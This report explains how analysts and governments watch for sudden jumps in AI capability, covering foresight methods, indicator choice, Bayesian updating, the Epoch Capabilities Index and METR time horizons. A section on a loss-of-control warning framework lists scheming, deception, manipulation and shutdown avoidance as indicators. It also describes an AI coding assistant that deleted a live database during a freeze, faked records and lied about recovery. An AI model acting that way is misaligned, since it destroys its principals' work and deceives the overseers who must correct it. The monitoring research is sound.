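# Early indicators of sudden capability jumps in AI systems and how governments monitor them

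## Gradual signals, sudden jumps and rare events

AI capability means the range of tasks that AI systems can do, how hard those tasks are and how reliably the systems do them. Capability has grown quickly since about 2010. Governments want to know early if the pace is about to change, because laws, safety tests and emergency plans take time to prepare. An early indicator is an observation that helps them anticipate such a change. Analysts call it a leading indicator if it is a regular measurement that changes before the event of concern.

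Nobody can predict with much confidence how AI will progress. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), written for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly wealthy countries, describes four scenarios in which progress could stall, slow, continue or accelerate. The researchers found too little evidence to rule out any of them. Their evidence ends in October 2025, and AI has since advanced beyond the plateau they described, which was at roughly that year's level. *AI Scenarios 2030*, published by the British Government Office for Science in June 2026, has only three trajectories, in which progress slows, continues or takes off.

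### Weak signals and wild cards

Two terms for early warnings and surprises come from business strategy and from foresight, the organised study of possible futures. In *Managing Strategic Surprise by Response to Weak Signals* (1975), the management scholar Igor Ansoff pointed out that most of the firms caught by the oil crisis of the 1970s already had modern forecasting and planning systems. Before then, the usual explanation for the unexpected crises companies had faced since the early 1950s was that they lacked such systems.

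Conventional planning relied on strong signals, information clear enough to plan around. Ansoff wanted firms to use weak signals as well, which are early, ambiguous signs of a change that may grow slowly. Hiltunen (2010), in *Weak Signals in Organizational Futures Learning*, quotes Ansoff's later description of such signs as "still too incomplete to permit an accurate estimation of their impact". In AI, a weak signal might be a model that solves one problem in fifty on a test where every earlier model scored zero. A single result is not enough to tell whether this is luck or the start of a steep rise.

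Ansoff argued that a firm that waits until its information is good enough for planning will face one crisis after another, but a firm that acts on vague information cannot make a specific plan. He therefore proposed a graduated response, in which the firm starts with inexpensive steps that keep its options open, such as closer monitoring, and commits more only as it learns more about the threat. Its knowledge grows in stages, from sensing that trouble is coming, to knowing the threat's source and then its shape, to having responses ready and being able to forecast their results.

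Ansoff also described filters that can keep a signal from affecting a decision. Someone has to look in the right place, the staff who see the signal have to believe it, and powerful managers have to let it influence their decisions. Hiltunen reports the objection that Ansoff offered no research basis for his ideas. She also found it difficult to use his scheme for matching responses to signal strength, because the strength of a signal is hard to judge. Counting signals does not solve this, because publicity can make an issue seem further along than it is, and secrecy can almost completely hide a real change. Both are problems in AI, where companies advertise some results and withhold others.

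A wild card is a rare, high-impact event that people judged unlikely beforehand. Mendonca, Cunha and colleagues (2004), in *Wild cards, weak signals and organisational improvisation*, added that wild cards are sudden and can change the course of a trend. They proposed that organisations scan for weak signals of the wild cards they can anticipate and practise improvising for the rest.

A weak signal is evidence that exists now, while a wild card is an event that may or may not give any warning. Writers often confuse the two, and they also confuse wild cards with slow changes that nobody was following. Hiltunen reviewed fifteen examples that earlier authors had called wild cards and classed seven as gradual changes, including the moves from horses to cars and from typewriters to computers. Only four were clear wild cards, including an asteroid strike and the attacks of September 11, 2001, and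 the other four had features of both. One researcher's classification of a short list cannot establish how often surprises turn out to have been gradual, but it does show how easily people mistake slow changes for sudden events. Hiltunen concluded that true wild cards are distinguished by their speed, which also makes weak signals a poor guide to them.

Government foresight offices use the pair mainly in horizon scanning, the systematic search for signs of change that could bring threats or opportunities. The Government Office for Science's *The Futures Toolkit* (2024), a manual for British officials, defines weak signals as "early warning signs of change, intuitively thought to be significant". As "intuitively" implies, scanners rely on judgement at this stage. Under the *Horizon Scanning Guide*, a handbook for European environmental policy, they then group related weak signals into an emerging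 issue, which may grow into a trend or die away. Scanners use sources well beyond the news, and the OECD's *Using foresight to anticipate emerging critical risks* includes patent analysis and crowd forecasting, in which many people estimate the chance of an event.

Officials use wild cards at a later step, when they test a policy against futures they do not expect. The Toolkit contrasts this with forecasting models, which project past trends using fixed assumptions about how the system works and become less reliable as the world changes. The Government Office for Science offers the five scenarios in *AI Scenarios 2030* for the same purpose, to check plans against unanticipated shocks and provide early warnings, but gives no probabilities for them.

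It is hard to tell how well these methods work. The applicants for iKnow, an EU-funded foresight project, complained that methods for detecting wild cards and weak signals were "woefully underdeveloped", according to the EU research service CORDIS. CORDIS's *Preparing for the unknown* reports that the project produced 44 scenarios and several frameworks for classifying what scanners find. Years later, the OECD's *Building capacity in technology horizon scanning* (2026), which draws on 129 exercises from 2020 to 2025, still lists interpreting early signals among the main challenges. People measure AI constantly, which gives it an advantage over most subjects of foresight.

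### How developers build and test AI models

Most of those measurements are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, such as a few hundred science questions with known answers. Analysts run the same benchmark on one model after another and compare the scores. A benchmark stops being informative once models get nearly everything right. Analysts pay most attention to frontier models, those at or near the highest capability reached so far.

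Training adjusts a model's parameters, a very large set of numbers, so that the model gets better at some objective. Training compute is the amount of calculation this takes. According to figures that Hobbs and colleagues cite, the training compute of frontier models has more than quadrupled each year since 2010. The amount of training data has grown 2.6-fold a year and the number of parameters 2.4-fold.

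During pretraining, a language model learns to predict text across a very large collection of documents. Models have become predictably more capable as developers increased parameters, data and compute, and researchers call these regularities scaling laws. Scaling laws describe past data, and Hobbs and colleagues stress that they do not guarantee that the next increase will bring a useful improvement.

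Reinforcement learning usually comes after pretraining. The model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers have used this method to build reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer. The extra steps need more computing power each time someone uses the model. A developer can raise scores this way without a larger pretraining run, so an analyst who tracked only the size of pretraining runs would miss the gain.

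A developer tests a finished model, may use it inside the company, and releases it weeks or months later, if at all. Outsiders usually date a model by its release, so their record of progress runs late, by an amount that varies from model to model.

### Four things called a jump

People use the word "jump" for four developments. A one-time jump is a sudden rise in capability after which progress returns to its earlier rate. An acceleration is a lasting increase in the rate of progress. Capability can also rise smoothly, with no sudden change in scores, but have abrupt effects once it passes the level at which a system becomes useful for some job. Finally, a release can make public an ability that may have existed inside a company for months.

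The invented scores below illustrate a one-time jump, an acceleration, and a smooth rise past 35, the score a system needs to do a particular job.

| Year | One-time jump | Acceleration | Smooth rise | Can AI do the job, in all three cases? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 | No |
| 2 | 20 | 20 | 20 | No |
| 3 | 30 | 30 | 30 | No |
| 4 | 55 | 55 | 40 | Yes |
| 5 | 65 | 80 | 50 | Yes |
| 6 | 75 | 105 | 60 | Yes |

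The one-time jump and the acceleration have the same scores through year 4 and first differ in year 5. An employer who checks only whether AI can do the job cannot tell any of the three cases apart, because the answer changes from no to yes in the same year each time. A trend break is a point at which a measured series changes level or slope. The one-time jump changes level in year 4, the acceleration changes slope that year, and the smooth rise has no trend break.

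Steady progress can look like a sudden jump when outsiders see only released models. Suppose that the technology follows the same smooth rise of 10 points a year, but the developer releases one model in year 2 and the next in year 5. The best public score stays at 20 for three years and then rises to 50. Outsiders see a gain of 30 points in one year, although the technology improved by only 10 in that year.

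These cases call for different responses. After a one-time jump, a government has to reassess the risks of current models, but it only has to bring forward its timetable for later ones once. An acceleration keeps shortening the timetable. Officials can foresee a smooth rise past a threshold if they know where the threshold is, so they need to study what each dangerous or useful task requires. To find hidden abilities, they need information from inside the companies.

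A plateau in AI progress is not necessarily reassuring either. Leicht (2024), in *Future AI Progress Might Not Be Linear. Policymakers Should Be Prepared*, argued that a plateau would make policymakers complacent while computing power kept getting cheaper. When a new method arrived, developers could apply all of that power to it at once. If language models had first appeared when compute was a hundred times more cost-efficient, he argued, they would have progressed much faster and governments would have had much less time to react. Leicht presented such a rebound as a possibility and did not estimate how large it would be. This possibility is still a reason to keep measuring inputs such as compute when benchmark scores are flat.

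Real data can be as ambiguous as year 4 of the table. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, measures a model's time horizon. This is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Citing METR, the Government Office for Science puts the time horizon of frontier models on software tasks at about 4 minutes in March 2024 and 12 hours in February 2026. It therefore grew 180-fold in 23 months, doubling about every three months. Hobbs and colleagues, with data to October 2025, gave a doubling time of seven months. At that rate, the time horizon would have grown from 4 minutes to only about 40 minutes over the same 23 months.

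The gap may reflect an acceleration, but a rate calculated from two dates depends heavily on which models are at either end, and a one-time jump between them would also raise it. The Government Office for Science also cautions that the time-horizon measure covers particular tasks at partial reliability, and that a 12-hour time horizon does not imply the same autonomy in other kinds of work.

### Who watches, and how the work proceeds

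Several kinds of organisation follow these numbers. Government testing institutes, such as Britain's AI Security Institute, examine models directly, sometimes before release. Regulators collect the information companies must report by law, and intelligence agencies monitor foreign developers. Independent evaluators such as METR publish measurements that anyone can check, and forecasters use them to estimate the dates and probabilities of future advances.

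Foresight bodies take the widest view. The School of International Futures, working for the Government Office for Science, studied eight countries that build foresight into policy-making, including Canada, Finland, Singapore and the United States. Policy Horizons Canada, the Canadian government's foresight body, warned in the first report of its AI project, *Foresight on AI* (2025), that the technology could develop too fast for decision makers to keep up.

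*The Futures Toolkit* divides foresight work into three questions: what is changing, what that means, and what to do now. For AI capability, the work has six steps, which year 4 of the table can illustrate.

1. Choose indicators. Analysts decide in advance which measures are likely to move before the change that worries them.
2. Measure. They put models from different years on one scale, so that a 55 and a 30 are comparable.
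3. Test for a change. They ask whether a gain of 25, after gains of 10, is larger than ordinary variation would produce.
4. Find the cause. A new training method might lift scores once, whereas AI that speeds up AI research could keep raising the rate.
5. Estimate the odds. They judge how likely the rare and harmful outcomes have become.
6. Act. Officials decide what the warning justifies.

An agency that finished every step before acting would run into Ansoff's dilemma, because the score that distinguishes a one-time jump from an acceleration isn't available until year 5. His graduated response suggests starting in year 4 with small measures, such as testing models more often and asking developers for the scores of unreleased models. The agency would gain a year if the next score is 80 and lose some staff time if it is 65.

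## Choosing which indicators to watch

The first of the six steps is to decide what to watch. Many things have risen along with AI progress, from chip sales to exam scores, but most would keep rising whether or not progress was about to speed up. Pherson Associates' *Indicators* (2012), a set of training slides for intelligence and police analysts, defines an indicator as a set of observations that would be very unlikely to occur together without the event in question. One of its examples is a hidden drug laboratory. Covered windows, exhaust fans running in cold weather and bulk purchases of acetone each have innocent explanations, but few houses without a laboratory have all three.

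### What makes an indicator good

A good indicator changes early enough to be useful, distinguishes between possible futures, is hard to manipulate and is visible to people outside the AI companies.

How early an indicator needs to appear depends on the response it would trigger. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study for the research organisation RAND, argues that security measures should respond to a dangerous ability once a model demonstrates it, before the model goes on sale. Labour policy can wait for measurable effects on jobs if the government has already built the programmes it would need. A rise in unemployment might therefore come early enough for a government to expand retraining, but it would come far too late to prevent the misuse of biology.

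Pherson Associates recommends using a table to check whether indicators distinguish between futures, with mutually exclusive scenarios across the top and candidate indicators down the side. Analysts rate how likely each indicator is to appear in each scenario, and drop the indicators that are likely in all of them. Growing sales of AI subscriptions would probably fail this check, because they are likely in almost any future except a collapse.

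Manipulation is a serious problem in AI because companies compete on the same scores that analysts use. In 2025 Meta submitted a version of its Llama 4 Maverick model to LM Arena, a public leaderboard. Sarma and colleagues recount that Meta had tuned this version for conversational style and that it differed substantially from the model the public received. OpenAI paid for the development of FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics, and had access to most of the problems and solutions. The mathematicians who wrote the problems learned of this only on the day OpenAI announced its o3 model's score. OpenAI's access makes the score harder for outsiders to trust, though it does not prove that OpenAI trained on the problems. Independent testers can make manipulation harder by keeping questions secret and replacing them often.

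Companies also choose when to announce results, and usually do so when they release a model. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, suggests that companies instead publish their highest internal scores on a fixed schedule, such as every three months (reported in Mogensen and Stockton, *Beyond benchmarks*). According to *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026), outsiders can feasibly estimate the number of researchers and the use of computing power from public sources. For more sensitive matters, such as incidents in which an AI system subverts its developer's research, the paper recommends confidential reports to government.

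Few measures have all four qualities. Benchmarks can give early warning but do not reflect real working conditions. Data on how companies use AI do reflect those conditions, but they tend to arrive late. Analysts therefore need several indicators with different weaknesses.

### Mapping which abilities come first

*Artificial Canaries* (Cremer and Whittlestone, 2021) uses the term "canaries" for abilities whose arrival would show that many others are likely to follow. The name comes from the canaries that coal miners once took underground because the birds reacted to bad air before people did. The paper's method starts with an event of concern and has three steps.

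The first step is expert elicitation, a structured way to collect and combine expert judgements. Researchers ask experts what prevents the event they want to anticipate, and treat overcoming each obstacle as a milestone. Cremer and Whittlestone recommend asking people about what they know directly. A machine-learning researcher can describe the limits of the methods they use daily, and a psychologist can say which human abilities machines lack, but neither is an expert on when machines will match people.

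In the second step, the experts draw a causal graph. Each milestone is a point, and an arrow from A to B means that progress on A allows further progress on B. The experts can draw separate graphs and merge them in a moderated discussion, or build one together and vote where they disagree. In the third step, they identify the canaries, which are milestones with many outgoing arrows and bottlenecks on the only route to something important.

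Cremer and Whittlestone tried this on AI that matches an average adult on the mental abilities needed for economically relevant tasks. They took the obstacles from interviews with 25 experts in fields including computer science and neuroscience, then drew the arrows themselves. One chain ran from handling abstract concepts, to accounting for things that cannot be observed, to reasoning about causes. They identified three canaries:

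- representations that separate the elements of an input so that a system can recombine them, which they thought would support grammar, mathematics and forming concepts;
- flexible memory, which would allow a system to keep learning and to revise old interpretations;
- the ability to use concepts that are not visible in a scene, such as number or intention.

A causal graph shows why a sign matters, so critics can dispute a particular arrow. But this graph was only an illustration, because two people drew it without the group discussion that the method relies on. Its canaries are also hard to observe. Nobody can report that flexible memory has arrived without a test for it, and four years later experts were still asking for one. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports on a July 2025 workshop at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown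 University. Participants listed learning new facts and skills on the fly as a likely requirement for highly automated AI research, and found few measures of it.

Even a correct graph may give little warning, because the remaining milestones could follow a canary very quickly. Cremer and Whittlestone acknowledge this and suggest adding estimates of the delays to future graphs. They favour a low bar for including canaries because they would rather watch some false ones than miss a real one. They also warn that a map of the most important obstacles could help developers overcome them sooner.

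### Indications and warning

Intelligence agencies have a method, called indications and warning, for threats they can already describe. American analysts developed it during the Cold War to anticipate attacks by watching for troop deployments and build-ups of equipment. An indicator is something that analysts decide in advance to look for, and an indication is evidence that it is happening. The list of indicators guides what the agency collects, and enough indications trigger a response agreed beforehand.

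Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, applied the method for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank. They first defined the threat, which is a state in which operators can no longer prevent, limit or reverse unwanted behaviour by an AI system. With the help of a working group of companies and researchers, they then chose seven indicators:

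- scheming, or covertly pursuing unwanted goals while appearing to comply;
- manipulation of users or operators;
- deception;
- attempts to avoid shutdown or correction;
- acquiring resources without permission;
- competently pursuing a wrong goal learned in training;
- gradual loss of safe behaviour after release.

Next they looked for signs of each indicator in experiments and real use, and found some for every one. Finally they proposed warning levels from 0 to 5. At level 1, signs appear only in research. Level 2 covers isolated incidents in real use, and level 3 covers consistent patterns across different uses. At level 4, incidents are widespread and measurably harmful. At level 5, the means of control have failed and harm is occurring at scale.

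One of their cases shows how difficult it is to assign a level. In 2025 an AI coding assistant deleted a company's live database during a freeze on changes, created more than 4,000 fake user records and falsely claimed that the deletion was irreversible. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues describe this as isolated and quickly contained, which fits level 2. But they also find deception and an attempt to avoid correction, and their criteria for level 3 include two indicators in the same system. Analysts could reasonably disagree about the level unless they agreed beforehand which criterion takes priority. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues take no position on the current level, but they note that by level 4 such systems may already be in use at scale, so the upper levels may leave little time to act.

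The seven indicators concern how AI systems behave, and a model could become much more capable without showing any of them. The method can still be used for capability jumps. For example, an agency might use as an indicator that companies are keeping their best models internal for longer, which Toner and colleagues suggest tracking. If the normal delay before release had been two months, a documented delay of six would be an indication that this was happening. Two researchers interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) also named companies keeping models internal as a key milestone.

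### Contrasting a slow and a fast future

A third method is to write out a slow and a fast scenario in detail and list what would differ. *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?*, an essay from early 2025, does this for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as AI that can cost-effectively replace people in more than 95% of economic activity. In the slow scenario, AI has not transformed the world by 2035, while in the fast one, AGI could arrive soon after 2028. The main differences are below, where "AI agents" means systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision.

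| What to watch | Slow scenario | Fast scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Scores on mathematics and coding tests | Keep rising | Keep rising |
| Tasks without clear right answers | Little progress | Training methods extend to them |
| AI agents | Mostly unreliable | Wide use from 2026 |
| Effect of AI on AI research | Researchers work about twice as fast | Gains build on one another |
| Major new methods | One every few years | At least one a year |
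| Spending on data centres | May fall back for a time | Keeps growing geometrically |

Rising scores on mathematics and coding tests appear in both scenarios, so on their own they are weak evidence of which one is under way. Progress on tasks without clear right answers is more informative. The essay also gives dates, so readers can check it. On the fast path, major progress on many of the signs should come in 2025 and on nearly all of them in 2026. One sign was agents handling tasks that last several hours. The 12-hour time horizon of February 2026 fits this, at least for software tasks.

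The essay says that the effect of AI on AI research is probably the most important question, and that probably no one outside the leading companies will be able to see the answer. Even good data might not settle it, because Toner and colleagues found that people who expected fast progress and those who expected slow progress could each explain away contrary evidence. If a model struggles to use a mouse and keyboard, people who expect slow progress see a lasting limit, while those who expect fast progress see poor software that someone will soon fix. If AI takes over more research tasks, people who expect fast progress see the start of an acceleration, while those who expect slow progress reply that those were the easy tasks.

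Both sides can reduce this problem by stating beforehand what would change their minds. There is no agreed list of such indicators yet. The subject came up in 22 of the interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, but the most concrete answer, coding ability, came up only eight times. Cotra favours a panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute, in which 100 to 200 experts and skilled forecasters make detailed predictions for the next six months, year and five years. Researchers can then compare the predictions with what happened.

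### Which indicators move first

All three methods produce candidates of very different kinds. The table arranges them roughly from early to late.

| Family | Example | When it changes | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Chip purchases, research budgets, staff | Before or during development | More resources do not guarantee a better model |
| Training results | Pretraining loss | During training | Developers hold most of the data |
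| Test scores | Benchmarks | After training, before wide use | Manipulation; tests become too easy |
| Discoveries | A solution to an open scientific problem | Once a model has the ability and someone applies it | Irregular; companies choose which to announce |
| Economic use | Productivity, hiring | After businesses adopt the system | Slow adoption can hide an advance |
| Incidents | An agent deletes a database | When something goes wrong | Victims may not notice or report it |

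Inputs are early indicators and fairly easy to measure, but they are only loosely connected to ability. Sarma and colleagues rate trends in compute and investment as highly robust signals, the continuation of scaling laws as medium, and forecasts of economic impact as low. They use "robust" to mean consistent and independent, not accurate. Trends in inputs miss gains from new training methods, and a company can cut spending for financial reasons even when its research is going well.

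Inputs generally change early, but staff numbers are an exception. Toner and colleagues note that if AI took over research quickly, it could sideline human employees before hiring or layoffs changed. Job data might then show a steady trend while AI progress was accelerating.

Training results measure the model more directly. Pretraining loss measures how badly a base model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. If a company needs half as much compute as before to reach the same loss, its methods have improved, and it knows this before it has a product to test. Outsiders learn this only if the company tells them. A lower loss also does not show which practical tasks the model can now do.

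Discoveries have an advantage over ordinary test scores because a model cannot have memorised the answer to a problem that nobody had solved. But they are weak evidence about timing, because they also depend on which problems people give the model. Incidents come too late to warn of the harm they cause, but a small one can be an early sign of a larger one, so analysts who use indications and warning methods collect even minor cases.

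### How much one sign should change a belief

Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 10% chance that AI is on a fast path and a 90% chance that it is on a slow one. The analyst then sees a sign that has a 60% chance of appearing on the fast path and a 20% chance on the slow one. The likelihood ratio, which measures how strongly the sign favours the fast path, is 60% divided by 20%, or 3.

Among 1,000 possible worlds that match the analyst's beliefs, progress is fast in 100, and the sign appears in 60 of those. It also appears in 180 of the 900 slow worlds. Of the 240 worlds with the sign, 60 are fast, so the analyst should now give the fast path a probability of 60/240, or 25%. Odds give the same result, since the starting odds are 1 to 9 and multiplying by 3 gives 3 to 9.

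The slow path is still three times as likely, even though the sign is three times as common on the fast one. If the sign does not appear by the expected date, the probability of the fast path falls to about 5%, because the sign is absent in 40 fast worlds and 720 slow ones.

These results depend on estimates of the two probabilities. If the sign had a probability of 0.4 in the slow world, the likelihood ratio would be 1.5 and the belief would rise only to 14%. It is not clear who can supply good estimates. Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) considered skilled forecasters as a partial substitute for technical experts, but some doubted that forecasting skill would carry over to such new and technical questions. Analysts can address some of this uncertainty by trying a range of values and checking whether their conclusion still holds.

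A second sign with the same probabilities would raise the belief from 25% to 50%, but only if the two signs are independent within each world. Suppose the first sign is a high score on a mathematics benchmark and the second is a rise in a capability index. Analysts estimate this index, a single number for general ability, from many benchmarks, including the mathematics one. If the index rose only because of that score, it adds no evidence, and the belief should stay at 25%.

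Usually the overlap is only partial. The correct rule for two signs, A and B, is

likelihood ratio of A and B together = likelihood ratio of A × likelihood ratio of B once A is known.

Suppose that, once the benchmark score is high, the index rises with probability 0.9 in a fast world and 0.75 in a slow one. A rise in the index then has a likelihood ratio of only 1.2, so the belief in a fast world goes from 25% to about 29%. An analyst who treated the index and the benchmark score as independent evidence would have reported 50%.

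This mistake is easy to make with AI, because one strong new model can raise many scores in the same week. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) adds that several benchmarks reaching their ceilings in quick succession can be misleading, since their relative difficulty is unknown. Forecasts have the same problem. Surveys, prediction markets and compute-based models have all moved towards earlier dates, and Sarma and colleagues treat this as a stronger signal because the methods are independent. They also warn that forecasters and AI companies share social networks and incentives, which can produce shared errors. If all three kinds of forecast moved because of the same test results, their agreement deserves much less weight than three separate findings would.

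### Signs that nobody listed

Any list chosen in advance can miss the change that matters. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), specific abilities sometimes appear unpredictably while overall performance improves steadily. The report gives the example of models becoming sharply better at adding large numbers once people prompted them to work step by step. An analyst who expected this ability to improve gradually with model size would have been watching the wrong indicator. Cremer and Whittlestone's method has a similar limitation, since it can find canaries only for events someone has already thought of.

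A list can also make analysts less attentive. Pherson Associates warn that a narrow or outdated list can encourage analysts to dismiss new evidence and can falsely reassure the people they advise. The companies or governments being watched may learn what is on the list and adapt. Regular reviews help with all these problems, but a review by the same people may repeat the same assumptions.

Open-ended horizon scanning can fill some of the gap. For example, scanners could notice a new prompting technique that is on nobody's list. But scanning produces many false alarms. It also provides weaker evidence, because an analyst who has already seen a striking result cannot easily judge how likely it would have been if AI progress were slow. Scanning and a fixed list work better together. When scanners find something surprising, analysts can add it to the list, write down how likely further examples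 would be in each scenario, and give it full weight only when another example appears.

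## Measuring AI capability on one scale over several years

Analysts need measurements that cover enough years to show a trend, and a single benchmark rarely provides them. A benchmark can't separate two models that both score near 0% or both score near 100%, even if one is much more capable, and models often pass through the range between those extremes in months. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* gives an example of each extreme. GPT-2 was far more capable than its predecessor GPT, but both would score zero on FrontierMath. Two later OpenAI models, o1 and o3, would both get nearly everything right on WinoGrande, an older test of common-sense reasoning.

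A benchmark is saturated once the best models reach its upper limit, and saturation already affects safety decisions. In early 2026, Anthropic had to judge whether its model Claude Opus 4.6 could automate the jobs of its entry-level researchers. Most of the company's tests of autonomous work were saturated, so it relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*.

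Three measures cover longer periods. The research organisation Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a capability index, METR measures the difficulty of tasks by how long they take people to complete, and AI developers track pretraining loss.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) uses the method of *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind developed with DeepMind's funding. They assume that

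score = σ(α(C − D))

- *score* is the share of a benchmark's questions that a model answers correctly, from 0 to 1.
- *C* is the model's capability.
- *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, on the same scale as C.
- *α* is the benchmark's slope. It is high if the questions are all about equally hard, so that scores rise steeply once models reach that level.
- *σ* is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1.

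A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%, because σ(0) = 0.5. On a hypothetical benchmark with a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 3, a model with a capability of 2.55 would score σ(3 × 0.55) = σ(1.65), or 84%.

The researchers estimated that the best models gained about 0.55 units of capability a year. The table shows how scores on the invented benchmark would change if that pace stayed constant.

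| Year | Capability | Score | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 4% | |
| 2 | 1.45 | 16% | 12 |
| 3 | 2.00 | 50% | 34 |
| 4 | 2.55 | 84% | 34 |
| 5 | 3.10 | 96% | 12 |
| 6 | 3.65 | 99% | 3 |

An analyst who saw only the scores would wrongly report an acceleration in year 3 and a slowdown in year 5.

Nobody can observe capability, difficulty or slope directly, so the researchers had a computer search for the values that best reproduced the scores they had collected. Because the scale has no natural zero or unit, many sets of values would fit equally well, so they fixed WinoGrande's difficulty at 0 and its slope at 1.

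The formula can then compare models that have no benchmark in common. Suppose one model scored 50% on the invented benchmark and another scored 88% on WinoGrande. Both results imply a capability of 2, since σ(1 × 2) is 88%. The comparison works only if enough other models have scores on both benchmarks to establish how much harder one is than the other.

The original data set has 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. It excludes models with results on three or fewer benchmarks. A complete set would have 6,802 scores, so about four-fifths of the possible results are missing. Some scores came from Epoch AI's own tests and others from outside sources that often ran different models with different software.

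On benchmarks with more than 25 results, the formula explained an average of 71% of the variation in scores. Some of the remaining variation reflects specialisation, which a single number cannot capture. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on a coding benchmark. On a benchmark that uses images, several Claude models did worse than predicted and Google's Gemini models did better. The researchers think they overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because few models had yet done well on them.

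Epoch AI scales its published index so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. In data through August 2026, Claude Fable 5 has the highest score, 162.5, with a 90% interval from 159.3 to 165.8. The width of that interval equals more than five months of progress at the recent pace. GPT-5.5 Pro and Claude Opus 5 are both within one point of Claude Fable 5, so the order of the three is uncertain.

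The size of a point on the index depends on the formula, and a rise from 150 to 160 may not have the same practical importance as one from 130 to 140. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* points out that Anthropic calculates its own version of the index with some internal benchmarks, so its scores are not directly comparable with the public ones.

To give the scores a practical meaning, the index's developers compared them with METR's time horizons. The two were closely related, and a gain of 0.55 units corresponded to a time horizon 7.6 times as long.

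### METR's time horizon

For its original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR timed human experts on tasks from two existing collections, HCAST and RE-Bench, and on 66 new, shorter tasks. It used the time people took to complete a task as the measure of its difficulty.

Next, AI agents attempt the same tasks, about eight times each according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*. For each model, METR fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the logarithm of the human time. One way to write it is

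chance of success = σ(β(log₂ h − log₂ t))

where *t* is the time a person needs, *β* is the steepness of the curve and *h* is the time horizon. When t equals h, the chance of success is 50%. Because the formula uses logarithms, going from 5 to 10 minutes counts as much as going from 5 to 10 hours.

Suppose a model has a time horizon of 12 hours and its curve has a steepness of 0.6. It would succeed 86% of the time on tasks that take a person 90 minutes. Its success rate would be at least 80% only on tasks that take a person about 2 hours and 25 minutes or less. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* includes 80% horizons for this reason. The horizons measure how hard tasks are for people, and an agent may need much more or less time.

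#### Models that outgrow the tasks

In the original paper, o3 had a time horizon of about 110 minutes. By early 2026, the tests were running short of hard tasks. In January, Ajeya Cotra predicted that the longest time horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours. In March, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reported that Claude Opus 4.6, released a few weeks after the prediction, had already reached about 12 hours.

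The 95% interval for that estimate ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The upper end is more than twelve times the lower one, and growth from one to the other would take over a year at one doubling every four months. Cotra gives several reasons for the uncertainty. The task set contains few very long tasks, and METR often had to guess how long people would take on them. The model also completed nearly all the other tasks, and with so few failures it is hard to estimate the task length at which its success rate falls to 50%.

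Adding harder tasks helps, but it changes the test. In January 2026 METR enlarged its task set and re-estimated 14 of the 33 models it had measured before. METR (2026) found that most of the new estimates fell within the old intervals. However, *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) compared seven models measured on both versions and found that a doubling on the old version corresponded to a 2.3-fold increase on the new one.

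An analyst who joined the two series without adjusting them would therefore see growth speed up by about a fifth, even if the models were improving at a constant rate. The estimate is rough because it is based on only seven models, and the true stretch could be almost nothing or nearly twice the estimate.

METR published another update on 20 November 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, concluded that the abilities that matter for AI research were also getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises coverage by MIT Technology Review, reports that the update added tasks that would take people far longer than the earlier ones, as well as more open-ended work. METR had to estimate how long people would need for the added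 tasks. Timing an expert on a 200-hour task would take five working weeks, and one attempt would give little information about how much experts differ.

METR treats the average time of successful human attempts as exact. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) instead allowed for failed attempts, small samples and guessed times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons themselves were much less certain, and a consistent error as large as the usual difference between people would make them too long or too short by a factor of 2.3. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had used more skilled people for the harder tasks, which could also bias the doubling time.

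The time a task takes humans is also an uneven guide to its difficulty for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that each doubling of human time adds the same difficulty. Among tasks that take humans 2 to 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly any harder for AI. Raising the time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes therefore takes much less improvement than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The time horizon grew from 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026, and the growth up to 30 minutes may have looked faster than the underlying improvement.

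#### Whether the tasks resemble real work

METR's time-horizon graph has become one of the best-known pictures of AI progress. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* criticises a common reading of it, that AI may soon replace a large share of knowledge workers. The graph's tasks are mostly software problems whose answers a computer can check, and much office work has no such answers.

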